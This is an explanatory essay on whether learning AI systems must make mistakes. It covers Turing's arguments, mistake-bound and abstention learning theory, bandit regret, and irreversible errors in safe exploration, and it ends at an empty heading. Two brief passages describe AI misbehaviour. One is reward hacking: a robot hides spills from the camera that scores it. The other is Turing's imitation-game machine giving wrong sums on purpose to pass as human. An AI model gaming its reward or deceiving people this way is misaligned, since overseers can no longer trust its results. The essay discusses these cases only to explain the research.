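# Should AI Systems Make Mistakes as They Learn? Error Tolerance and the Demand for Reliability

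## What counts as a mistake, and why would anyone want a machine to make one?

In machine learning, developers let a program adjust itself to examples or to the results of its own attempts, instead of writing out every rule it will follow. Such a program makes many mistakes as it learns, but the people who rely on it would rather it made none. A mistake, or error, is an output or action that is worse than the correct one by the standard set for the task. Error tolerance is the rate and severity of mistakes that designers, users or the law accept. People were asking how much error a learning machine should be allowed before the first electronic stored-program computer worked.

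In February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on a computer of that kind, the Automatic Computing Engine, which he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. The lecture appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Towards the end, Turing discussed whether a machine could show intelligence and said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He asked for what he called fair play for machines. Mathematicians sometimes blunder when they try a new technique, and their colleagues overlook the blunder and let them try again, but Turing expected that a machine would get no mercy.

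### The argument behind the remark

Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing himself had proved that no mechanical procedure can answer certain precisely stated questions in every case. Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gives the example of asking a machine whether another machine, described in full, will ever answer "Yes" to any question.

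Suppose somebody claims that a machine M can answer all questions of this form. A sceptic can build a machine D that contains a copy of M. Whatever anyone asks D, it runs M on the question "Will D ever answer Yes?" and returns the opposite of M's verdict. If M's verdict is yes, D only ever answers no, and if M's verdict is no, D answers yes. M therefore either gives a wrong verdict on D or never reaches one.

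So a machine that may never give a wrong result must sometimes give no result. Turing's opponents thought this set machines apart from people, because a mathematician who gets stuck can look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replied that the comparison was uneven, since the mathematician makes errors too. If the machine may occasionally give a wrong answer where it would otherwise give none, the theorem no longer separates the two. He made the point again in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report that the laboratory's director dismissed as a schoolboy's essay and that Turing never published. He wrote there that the objection depends on requiring the machine to make no mistakes, which is not a requirement for intelligence.

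The same report includes a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. A teacher sets the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and Gauss immediately writes down 483, presumably because he has noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and used a formula. A foolish teacher might call this a mistake, since Gauss did not add the numbers one at a time. Turing then changes the exercise. The class gets five sums with equal steps, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199, in which the ninth number is 112 instead of the 111 that equal steps would give. Gauss might well miss this, apply his formula and answer 1,887. The correct total is 1,888, and a pupil who added term by term would be unlikely to make that error.

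The shortcut saves labour because it skips the steps that would have exposed the odd term. Turing had written as early as 1945 that a machine might display intelligence, and play very good chess, at the risk of occasional serious mistakes. Copeland connects that remark with heuristic search, or searching by rules of thumb that usually work but carry no guarantee. In a talk of about 1951, Turing went further and called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method. He based this on the "well known fact" that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods, but this was an observation about people he had met, and he offered no evidence for it.

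The 1947 remark is also stronger than the logic supports. If M answered only when it had found a sound proof, it would never be wrong, but it would be silent on D and on infinitely many other questions of the same form. If there were only finitely many gaps, somebody could fill them in by hand and have a machine that decides every case, which the theorem rules out. An infallible machine is therefore possible if people accept silence or "I don't know" as an answer, and whether it would count as intelligent depends on how often it fell silent. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result, that an AI that always answers, however the question is worded, must get some basic arithmetic problems wrong, and can avoid this only if it is able to say "I don't know". Turing was careful about the reverse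 inference, telling his audience that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine may show once it makes no pretence at infallibility.

### Broken machines and wrong answers

In his 1950 paper, Turing also responded to people who believed that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought they had confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine works as designed but its output, interpreted as a statement, is false. A working machine could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. More usefully, it could draw general conclusions from particular cases, and Turing expected any method of doing this to produce false results occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that most English children decide from what they have seen that everybody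 speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The children err because they have too few cases, whereas machine D defeats M even if M has all the information there is. Learning systems err mostly for the same reason as the children, and the theorems about that kind of error do not depend on Gödel's work.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to pour tea. If a joint seizes and the pot drops, that is an error of functioning, and a mechanic can repair the joint. If every joint works but the robot overfills a small cup because it has only poured into large ones, that is an error of conclusion, and the remedy is more experience with small cups. Learning blurs Turing's distinction a little, because nobody specified what the robot should do with this cup, so it is hard to say whether it has departed from its design. Turing anticipated this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine will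 often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

Whether an output is a mistake also depends on the standard. In Turing's imitation game a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation, and he supposed that a machine programmed to play it would deliberately get sums wrong, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Those answers are errors in arithmetic and good moves in the game. (One of the specimen answers in the paper gives 105621 as the sum of 34957 and 70764, which is 100 too low. Turing passes over it without comment.)

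### How a system learns from being wrong

One way to teach the robot starts from a stock of photographs of cups, each with a label that gives the amount of tea in the cup. The robot's program contains a formula with many adjustable numbers. The formula predicts the amount in each photograph, a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into a single figure, and the training procedure shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so that the figure falls. It then does this again, perhaps millions of times. Computer scientists call this supervised learning. If x is a photograph, y its label and h(x) the prediction, the usual loss for a quantity such as volume is the squared error, (y − h(x))². For a choice among categories it can be simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training lowers the average loss over all N examples:

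(1/N) × [L(y₁, h(x₁)) + ... + L(y_N, h(x_N))]

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their initial training in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of a stored text and adjusting to what actually comes next. Training of this kind depends on errors, because a formula that already matched every label would leave nothing to correct.

The computer scientists Barto and Dietterich explain in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that the aim is a low expected loss on new cases from the same source, and that a formula with no errors on the stored examples may do badly on new ones. If the assistant who labelled the photographs sometimes misread the measuring jug, a formula that reproduces every label reproduces the misreadings too, which is called overfitting. A standard remedy is to penalise complicated formulas, accepting some errors on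 the stored examples in order to make fewer on new cases.

Labels can teach the robot how far to tilt the pot only if somebody knows the right tilt for each cup and can write it down. When nobody does, but anyone can judge the result, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score, called the reward, might be the amount of tea that lands in the cup, minus a penalty for tea on the table. The rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation is called its policy.

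In 1950, Turing outlined this idea by describing a machine in which a punishment signal made the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal made them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noticed that a reward gives the learner little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Unlike a label, a reward doesn't supply the right answer and only grades the one the learner tried.

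That is why reinforcement learning needs exploration, which means trying actions to learn what their results are. Somebody who looks for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the name on sight and can stop. The learner cannot recognise the best tilt this way, because a tilt is best only in comparison with all the others, and so, Barto and Dietterich conclude, "it is logically necessary to examine the inferior alternative." If R(x) is the reward for action x and x* is the best action, a learner that chooses x loses R(x*) − R(x) in reward. Researchers call the total reward lost over all rounds, compared with a stated better policy, regret. The learner cannot calculate its own loss without knowing x*, which is what it is looking for. But it stores what it finds, so it searches less as it gains experience.

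To "examine" the worse option, the learner only has to get information about it, by any means. The robot could try a bad tilt in a computer simulation, or watch a person make the mess.

Trial and error of this kind matters more to AI now than it did a few years ago. Developers often use reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on stored data. Capability improvements increasingly come from that stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news report on the International AI Safety Report.

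A wrong prediction on stored data has very different consequences from a wrong action in the world, even if the same formula produces both. When a program misjudges the volume of tea in a photographed cup, the photograph doesn't change and only a little electricity is wasted. When a robot arm tilts a teapot too far, tea spills on the table, and the robot has to make its next decision with less tea in the pot. The consequences depend on what the output controls. If the volume estimate controlled a valve, a wrong prediction could make the cup overflow.

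The reward can also differ from what the designers want. If a camera scores a robot on keeping a table dry, the robot might get full marks by spilling the tea on the carpet, where the camera cannot see it. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The carpet's owner will call the spill a mistake even though it earned a high reward.

### Must, may and should

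People who defend machine error tend to run three claims together, and the tea robot helps to pull them apart.

The claim that learners *must* err concerns what is possible, for example that a robot that starts without information about cups cannot pour correctly every time. Mathematics and experiment can settle it, given assumptions about what information the robot starts with and who can help it. The claim that learners *may* err concerns permission. If a tearoom owner agrees to tolerate a week of spills, whether she is right to do so depends on who gets wet and what they receive in return. The claim that learners *should be designed* to err concerns engineering. The builder makes the robot try some tilts that it currently rates as worse, because the results will improve its pouring later. Turing leaned this way when he recommended giving a learning machine a random element to help its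 search.

None of these claims implies the others. If a robot cannot learn to pour boiling water near toddlers without scalding one, it makes sense to keep it away from them, and a scald would not be excusable just because it was unavoidable. People also often permit errors that a more expensive machine would have avoided. And a builder may have good reason to plan thousands of bad pours in simulation even if the robot could have learned a passable technique by copying a waiter.

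Whether people should accept a mistake also depends on when it happens. Before release, the maker can choose the room, the liquid and the people present, and can correct the robot before anyone relies on it. After release, customers bear the consequences of its errors, often without having agreed to help train it.

Whether a mistake is tolerable also depends on whether the harm can be put right. If a robot spills cold tea on a tablecloth, a month of good service makes up for it. An error is irreversible when no later good performance can make up for the harm, as when the robot blinds a customer. Whether the error happens before or after the robot enters service is a poor guide to whether it is reversible. Boiling water scalds a technician in the workshop as badly as it scalds a customer, and most mistakes in the tearoom are easily cleaned up.

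### What fair play leaves open

Turing's argument bears mainly on the claim that machines must err, and it shows only that no machine can answer every question of a certain kind without ever being wrong. It can't be used to predict how many errors to expect, because it is consistent with a machine that is wrong once in a million answers and with one that is wrong every other time. It therefore doesn't justify excusing a bad error rate on the ground that all intelligent things make mistakes.

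Turing thought that some errors deserve patience and others don't. In his talk of about 1951, he said a machine would give itself away as a machine if it kept making the same sort of mistake and could neither correct itself nor be corrected from outside. He wanted to forgive the kind of mistakes made by a pupil who improves.

Turing's examples offer little evidence about who is harmed by mistakes, because hardly anyone in them is. A failed proof wastes paper, and the loser at chess, which he thought a suitable game for training a machine, loses only a game. By fair play he meant giving the machine another chance, as colleagues give a mathematician. A mathematician's blunder leaves the problem unchanged for the next attempt, but giving a machine another chance does not undo the injury to a customer who came in for tea and had her hand scalded.

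## Must a learner make mistakes?

A learner makes mistakes because it lacks information, and in some simple settings computer scientists can calculate how many mistakes the missing information will cause. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Nick Littlestone (1988) studied a learner that sees examples one at a time, answers yes or no to each, and then finds out whether it was right. A single fixed rule determines all the correct answers. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules that includes the right one, but doesn't know which it is. The mistake bound of a learning method is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples, whichever rule on the list is the right one.

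Suppose the tea robot works with an opaque flask of unknown size. Customers order a whole number of millilitres between 1 and 1,023, and before a waiter fills the empty flask the robot predicts whether the order will fit. Under rule 1 nothing fits, under rule 2 only an order of 1 millilitre fits, and so on up to rule 1,024, under which every order fits. (The list is Littlestone's, though the flask isn't.)

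### Ten mistakes from 1,024 rules

The robot can use the halving algorithm. It keeps every rule that agrees with what it has seen so far, and for each order it makes the prediction that most of those rules give. The waiter then pours, and the robot crosses off the rules that gave the wrong answer. Each time the robot is wrong, it crosses off at least half of the remaining rules. After one mistake at most 512 rules remain, after two at most 256, and after ten only one. The robot never crosses off the right rule, so the last one left is right and the robot makes no more mistakes. With N rules on the list, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

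No method can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes on this list. To prove it, suppose an adversary chooses the orders and hasn't yet chosen the flask's size. The adversary first orders 512 millilitres, which fits under half of the rules and overflows under the other half. Whatever the robot predicts, the adversary declares it wrong, which leaves 512 rules. The next order splits those in half, and the adversary contradicts the robot again. After ten rounds, one rule remains that agrees with all the adversary's answers. The robot would therefore have made the same ten mistakes with an honest waiter and a flask of the size given by that rule.

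Littlestone considered only deterministic learners, whose predictions an adversary can work out in advance. But mistakes can be unavoidable even without an adversary. If the flask is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 sizes, and each order splits the remaining rules in half, then each answer has a 50% chance of going either way, given the earlier answers. Any method, including random guessing, will then average five mistakes over the ten orders.

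The length of the list does not, in general, determine how many mistakes the robot must make. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 flasks leaks and the robot has to say, flask by flask, whether it leaks. The robot can answer "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows which flask leaks. This list also has 1,024 rules, but the robot makes only one mistake.

The two lists differ in how long an adversary can keep both answers open. Questions can be arranged in a tree, where each question has one follow-up for the answer yes and another for the answer no. The tree is complete to depth k if every series of k answers agrees with at least one rule on the list. The largest k for which such a tree exists is now called the Littlestone dimension. It is ten for the flask of unknown size and one for the leaky flask. An adversary can force that many mistakes on any deterministic learner by walking down the tree.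 A learner can also avoid making more than that many if it always gives the answer whose remaining rules have the larger dimension, because each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one. The halving algorithm sometimes does worse. Littlestone gives a list of nine rules on which it can make three mistakes, although another learner would make at most two.

None of this determines when the mistakes happen. Customers might order 200 millilitres every day for a year before anyone asks for 600. A year without errors would show only that the robot had learned to handle orders of 200 millilitres, and nine of its ten mistakes could still lie ahead.

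### The price of never being wrong

The adversary's argument works only if the robot has to answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let the learner abstain by saying "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. But a single wrong answer counts as failure of the whole run, though they tolerate a small probability of failure where observations are noisy. They call the framework KWIK, after the paper's title, and count abstentions instead of mistakes.

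The simplest KWIK method answers only if all the remaining rules agree. If they disagree, it abstains, learns the answer and crosses off the rules that were wrong. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a method that starts with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times.

This can happen with the flask. Suppose the flask is big enough for every order, and the first customer orders 1 millilitre, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. On the first order, only rule 1 predicts an overflow, and the other 1,023 rules predict a fit. The robot abstains, sees that the tea fits and crosses off rule 1. On the second order, only rule 2 predicts an overflow, and the robot abstains again. The same happens on every order up to the 1,023rd. No other method that is never wrong could abstain less often, because each time the one rule that predicts an overflow might be correct. On the same orders, the halving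 algorithm would predict a fit every time except possibly the last, when the two remaining rules disagree, so it would make at most one mistake.

If the robot guesses with the majority of the rules left on its list, it is either right or can rule out at least half of them, whereas an abstention is guaranteed to rule out only one. Avoiding all mistakes can therefore require many abstentions. According to Li and colleagues, when a rule requires several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold together, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that is never wrong may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2 to the power n/2.

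However, a learner can sometimes avoid mistakes with only a few abstentions. Suppose it must state how far various places on a map are from a hidden point. There are infinitely many candidate points, but three abstentions are enough. Each time the learner abstains, it is told the true distance, which rules out nearly all the candidates by placing the hidden point on a circle around the place in question. Three such circles meet in a single point if their centres don't lie on one line.

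A learner that is allowed even a few mistakes can abstain far less often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, allow the learner a fixed number of mistakes and minimise the abstentions. With 1,024 rules and one permitted mistake, the robot can follow the majority if fewer than 32 rules give a different answer, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then removes at least 32 rules, so the robot abstains at most 32 times before its mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, which the cautious method can resolve with about 30 more abstentions. If the robot adjusts the threshold as it goes, the bound on total abstentions falls to about 45, compared with 1,023 for a robot that may never be wrong. With two permitted mistakes the bound is about 30, and with ten it is zero.

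Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to climb one floor at a time, but a second egg lets them skip floors and risk breaking one.

Turing's infallible machine also had to leave some questions unanswered, but it could never answer them later, whereas a KWIK learner eventually can, provided that somebody supplies the answers it lacks. *Reliable prediction*, a page on an AI alignment wiki, describes a similar system that predicts a person's answers when it estimates that its predictions will be reliable and otherwise gathers training data. The person still has to do the work whenever the system abstains. Whether a real system learns to abstain also depends on how its scorers treat "I don't know".

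### Learners that write

A chatbot has far more choices than yes and no, and often nobody tells it when it is wrong. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count mistakes in an idealised version of its task. A language here means any infinite set of strings, such as all the valid programs in some programming language. The generator has a list of languages, one of which is the target. At each step it outputs a string it hasn't yet been shown, and then an adversary reveals a new string from the target. Any output outside the target is a mistake, but the generator isn't told directly when it makes one.

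Suppose two languages have exactly a million strings in common, and the adversary reveals those first. As long as some shared strings remain unseen, the generator can output one of them and be right whichever language is the target. At step 1,000,001 none remain, so the generator has to choose one language, and the adversary reveals a string from the other. The generator has then produced a million valid outputs followed by one invalid one. Earlier research on this problem measured only the step at which the last mistake occurs, and on that measure this generator does no better than one that was wrong at every step up to that point.

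For a finite list of N languages, Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound of log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, so 1,024 languages again cost at most ten. They adapt a method from Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, and it works like this:

1. Every language starts with a weight of 1.
2. The generator outputs the unseen string whose languages have the largest total weight.
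3. The adversary reveals a string, and the generator sets the weight of every language that lacks it to zero.
4. The generator doubles the weight of every language that contains the revealed string but not its own output.

The total weight never grows. The generator chose the heaviest string available, so the languages that contain the revealed string but not the generator's output weigh no more than those that contain the output but not the revealed string. The doubling in step 4 therefore adds no more than step 3 removes. The target contains every revealed string, so its weight doubles each time the generator makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of N, so M is at most log₂ N.

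The doubling makes the method efficient. Joshi and colleagues' result for the more general problem of answering questions from examples implies that a generator that only crossed off languages and followed the majority could make at least 511 mistakes on some lists of 1,024 languages. However, for every N, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list of N languages on which an adversary can force any generator to make log₂ N mistakes, rounded down.

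With a finite list, the same generator also makes its last mistake as early as any method can guarantee. With an infinite list, a generator can't always combine few mistakes with an early last mistake. If the target is the i-th language, one method makes at most about log i mistakes. But on some lists, any method that matches the best previous guarantees for the time of the last mistake must make a number of mistakes that grows linearly with i.

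In the proof, the generator faces the same dilemma at every stage. The adversary reveals strings that many languages share, and at the k-th stage each useful unseen string belongs either to language k alone or to all the later languages but not to k. If the generator switches to strings from the later languages, the adversary makes k the target, and the generator has made a mistake after its deadline for k. If the generator stays with k, it makes a mistake whenever the target is further down the list. To meet every deadline it must stay each time, so it makes a mistake at every stage before it reaches the target.

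### When the learner sees only what it tried

The generator receives a valid string at every step, but in many cases a learner that acts sees only the results of its own actions. If the tea robot refuses every order that it expects to overflow, it can't learn which refusals were wrong, because nobody pours the tea.

Statisticians study this problem with an imaginary slot machine that has several arms, each with its own unknown distribution of winnings. The player wants the largest total over many pulls. *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, describes a rule for two arms that Robbins, a statistician, proposed in 1952. The player pulls whichever arm has the better average so far, except at prearranged and increasingly rare times, when the player goes back to an arm that has had fewer pulls. In the long run, the average winnings per pull approach those of the better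 arm.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, measured the total loss as the expected regret compared with pulling the best arm every time. They proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls, and they worked out the constant. Besides gambling, they suggested a medical setting in which doctors assign treatments of unknown efficacy to a long series of patients.

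Say that treatment A cures a share p of patients and treatment B a smaller share q. The doctors know neither figure. For a large number of patients n, the number who receive B must be at least about

ln n / I, where I = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the regret is that number times p − q. The quantity I measures how strongly an average result on B counts against the idea that B is as good as A. If A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, I is about 0.02. Every tenfold increase in the number of patients then means about 113 more people on the worse treatment, and about 11 fewer cures. If A cures 90%, I is about 0.51 and a tenfold increase means only four or five more people on B. These figures describe the trend for large n, and for a few hundred patients they would be a poor guide.

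The loss can't stop growing, because a rule that does well whether A or B is better has to keep checking B. Suppose the doctors give B to only m of n patients. If B were slightly better than A, the same m results could still occur, with a probability of roughly e to the power −mI. The doctors would then make the same choices, and nearly all of the n patients would miss the better treatment. If m is noticeably smaller than ln n / I, that probability is large enough for the expected loss when B is better to grow like a power of n, which is much faster than a logarithm.

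Lai and Robbins require good performance whatever the true cure rates are. This excludes rules such as always prescribing A, which has no regret if A is better. Their proof also requires that the other world, where B is better, be possible. If the doctors knew that no treatment could cure more than 60% of patients, the proof would fail.

The wrong prescriptions also continue indefinitely because the doctors have to give B to learn about B. If they could see how each patient would have fared on both treatments, they could always prescribe the current leader, the treatment with the better average so far. The chance that the leader is the worse treatment would shrink exponentially, and the expected number of wrong prescriptions would stay finite however many patients came. Even without that information, the doctors can make wrong prescriptions increasingly rare. Lai and Robbins constructed rules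 that match their lower bound by returning to an apparently inferior treatment only while an optimistic estimate of it still reaches the leader's average. Under those rules, the loss per patient falls towards zero.

### How far the theorems reach

A learner must make mistakes if it has to answer or act, starts out ignorant, and meets the wrong examples in the wrong order, but any of these conditions can be absent.

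A learner can avoid mistakes if a helpful teacher, rather than an adversary, chooses the examples. If the waiter begins by showing the robot that 300 millilitres fit in the flask and 301 don't, only rule 301 is consistent with both examples, so the robot never makes a mistake. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines a teacher's demonstrations with a learner that mixes the KWIK and mistake-bound approaches.

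Good prior knowledge can also reduce mistakes. In the weighting method above, the generator could start with more weight on the languages judged likely. If the target starts with a share s of the total weight, Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis gives at most log₂(1/s) mistakes on a finite list. With half the weight on the target, the generator makes at most one mistake. But if a badly chosen prior gives the target only a millionth of the weight, the bound is 19, which is worse than the bound of ten for a list of 1,024 equally weighted languages.

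A learner can sometimes make few mistakes because the rule it has to learn is simple. Suppose that a cup leaks if it has any of certain defects, and the robot records 1,024 possible features of each cup. If any combination of features might matter, an adversary can force 1,024 mistakes. If only three matter, Littlestone's Winnow method makes at most 62, even though it starts without knowing how many matter or which ones. No method can guarantee fewer than 24 in that case.

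Such numbers are small because the lists are short, so the ten-mistake guarantee does not carry over to today's chatbots. Joshi and colleagues argue that their theory fits the stage of training in which developers show a language model questions with good answers written by experts. They point out that if the candidates are all the possible settings of a network with N adjustable 32-bit numbers, the logarithm of the number of candidates is up to 32N. For a network with a billion such numbers, the theorem guarantees no more than 32 billion mistakes. Real networks may do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that they will. Joshi and colleagues also prove that the usual way of training on such answers, which makes the experts' answers as probable as possible, can fail in cases where the weighting method succeeds.

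Most of the guarantees also assume that the right rule is on the list. Suppose that frothy tea takes up more room, which no rule on the robot's list allows for. The robot has seen 300 millilitres fit, so all its surviving rules agree that 290 will fit. The KWIK robot abstains only when its rules disagree, so it answers that the frothy tea will fit, with no warning that all the rules might be wrong, and the tea overflows. Li and colleagues state in their definition that if the true rule isn't among the candidates, the bound on abstentions should still hold, but the answers need not be accurate.

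Scattered errors in the data do less damage. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the adversary inserts M invalid strings, a gentler version of the weighting method makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) mistakes, where N is the number of languages. With 1,024 languages and five invalid strings, the maximum is 30 mistakes.

All of these counts weigh every mistake equally, so ten drops on a saucer count the same as ten scalded hands. They also include predictions that nobody acts on. Littlestone mentions a variant with a training phase in which mistakes aren't counted. The robot could then record its prediction, watch the waiter pour and compare. It might still be wrong ten times, but it would spill nothing, because it can learn the answer by watching the waiter, whatever it predicted. In the doctors' problem, however, a program could silently predict the result of treatment B for every patient on the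 ward, but it would learn nothing about B until somebody gave it to one of them.

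## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Giving one patient the worse of two treatments doesn't make the next patient sicker. Lai and Robbins's rules for choosing treatments depend on this. The first patient may die, but the death counts as one lost cure in the calculation, and doctors can use what they learned to treat thousands of others better. Most guarantees about learning depend on a similar assumption, that a learner can later make up for early losses.

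The assumption takes several forms. Some researchers assume that a single action can do only limited harm. Others assume that someone returns the system to its starting point from time to time, or that it can always get from any situation to any other. A less obvious form is to judge the learner only against what is still possible from its current situation. By that standard, a robot that has burned down the tearoom gets a perfect score for doing nothing afterwards, because no other robot could do better from that point.

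Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem called Heaven or Hell to show what happens without any such assumption. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, must choose between two. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell which is which until one round after it chooses, when it is too late to switch. Say that Heaven pays 1 point per round, Hell pays nothing, and the agent has 1,000 rounds left after it chooses. If it chooses wrongly, it loses 1,000 points. If either action is equally likely to be the good one, every method, including a coin toss, loses 500 points on average.

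By Littlestone's count, which weighs all mistakes equally, this agent is an excellent learner, since it makes at most one.

Builders can sometimes make errors recoverable by training a system in a laboratory or a simulation. Plaut and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently general agent will still face new situations after deployment. They call any irreversible error a catastrophe, even if it harms only one person.

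### Curiosity and the cat

Low regret may be too much to ask of an agent. A weaker goal is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's expected future reward eventually get arbitrarily close to the best still attainable from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap, like the robot in the ashes, can meet this standard. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even this goal leads to disaster if the agent has to reach it in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired precision.

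Their theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Inaccessible means roughly that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call losing that ability incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction.

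To see how the proof works, suppose the tea robot has poured tea into the fuse box nine times, received low rewards, and will never do it again, although the fuse box stays within reach. Now imagine a second world that is identical until the tenth pour, after which every reward is the maximum forever. Because the robot never pours a tenth time, its experience is the same in both worlds, and it can't tell which one it is in. In the second world, it keeps missing the maximum rewards it could get by pouring again, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The definition requires it to be asymptotically optimal in both worlds, so it must pour a tenth time. The same argument then requires an eleventh pour, and so on forever. If every pour has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 pours and less than 1% after 500.

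The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible. If there were one, the agent could stick with it, because there would be nothing better to look for. But Cohen and colleagues point out that all existing designs for asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average.

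The theorem puts no limit on how long the disaster could take, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will be destroyed within a useful lifetime. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world, including the absurd one in which the tenth pour into the fuse box brings permanent bliss. It wouldn't apply to a robot that dismissed that world as too unlikely to justify risking a fire. That robot would no longer be guaranteed to act optimally in the end, but that seems a sensible trade. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

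AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs all computable worlds and maximises its expected reward. It makes the same trade-off, because it may stop exploring once it judges the risk too high. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### When doing nothing is safe

Turing's infallible machine and the KWIK learner both avoided wrong answers by sometimes giving no answer. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask whether an agent can avoid catastrophe in the same way, without help.

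In their model, the agent already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. Say the tea robot can fill ordinary cups, and each customer brings a vessel x described by n numbers. The vessel's distance from an ordinary cup, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the vessel is. The robot can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit by pouring as usual. A pour earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for pouring changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and pouring into an ordinary cup earns more than 0. Unlike a KWIK learner, this robot learns nothing when it abstains.

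Liaw and Plaut's first theorem concerns a robot that always pours for its first customer. If the reward for pouring is 1 − L‖x‖ and the reward for abstaining is 0, the robot's regret on the first round is at least L‖x‖ − 1. Its expected regret is therefore at least L times the average of ‖x‖, minus 1. If that average is infinite, the expected regret is infinite too, and nothing the robot does later can reduce it.

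The average distance can be infinite even if every vessel is at a finite distance. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. With L = 1, the first pour loses 1 point half the time and 3 points a quarter of the time, so most robots would lose little. The average loss is infinite because of very rare, enormous losses. Many standard methods for the slot-machine problem begin by trying every arm once, whatever the circumstances, and the theorem applies to them. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from the first pour is also finite, but it could still be unacceptably large.

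The second theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose there are T = 1,000 customers, every vessel is at distance T from an ordinary cup, and L = 1. In one possible world every pour earns 1 point, and in another every pour earns 1 − 1,000 = −999. The robot can't tell the worlds apart until it pours, so the probability p that it ever pours is the same in both.

If the robot pours at least once and is in the bad world, it loses at least 999 points. If it never pours and is in the good world, it misses 1,000 points. With the two worlds equally likely, its expected regret is therefore at least

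p × 999/2 + (1 − p) × 1,000/2

This is a weighted average of 499.5 and 500, so it is never less than 499.5. The robot's regret therefore averages about half a point or more per customer in at least one of the worlds. The same holds for larger T, so no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of customers.

The distance has to grow with T for this proof to work. If the vessels stayed at distance 1,000 while the customers ran into the millions, it would be worth losing 999 to find out which world the robot was in. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, because a long enough run makes up for any single loss. A model with a trap the robot could never leave would be harsher, and arguably better suited to a fatal accident.

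The paper's own algorithm experiments only where the loss from a mistake is limited. The robot abstains whenever the vessel is further from an ordinary cup than the natural logarithm of T, which is about 6.9 for a thousand customers and 13.8 for a million. The algorithm divides the vessels within that distance into small groups of similar ones and records the average reward for each group. The robot pours unless the group's record already shows that pouring loses points, even after allowing for bad luck and for differences within the group. It therefore pours into some vessels that it has never tried, and some of those pours will be mistakes. With a million customers and L = 1, each such mistake loses about 14 points at most.

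Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret of this algorithm grows more slowly than T if the vessels are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bound has two parts. The first covers what the robot loses while it learns, and grows like T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2) times a power of the logarithm of T. The second covers the good pours that the robot never attempts, and is T times the probability that a vessel is too unfamiliar to touch. They also assume that the robot knows L and the amount of noise in its rewards beforehand.

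### Asking somebody who knows

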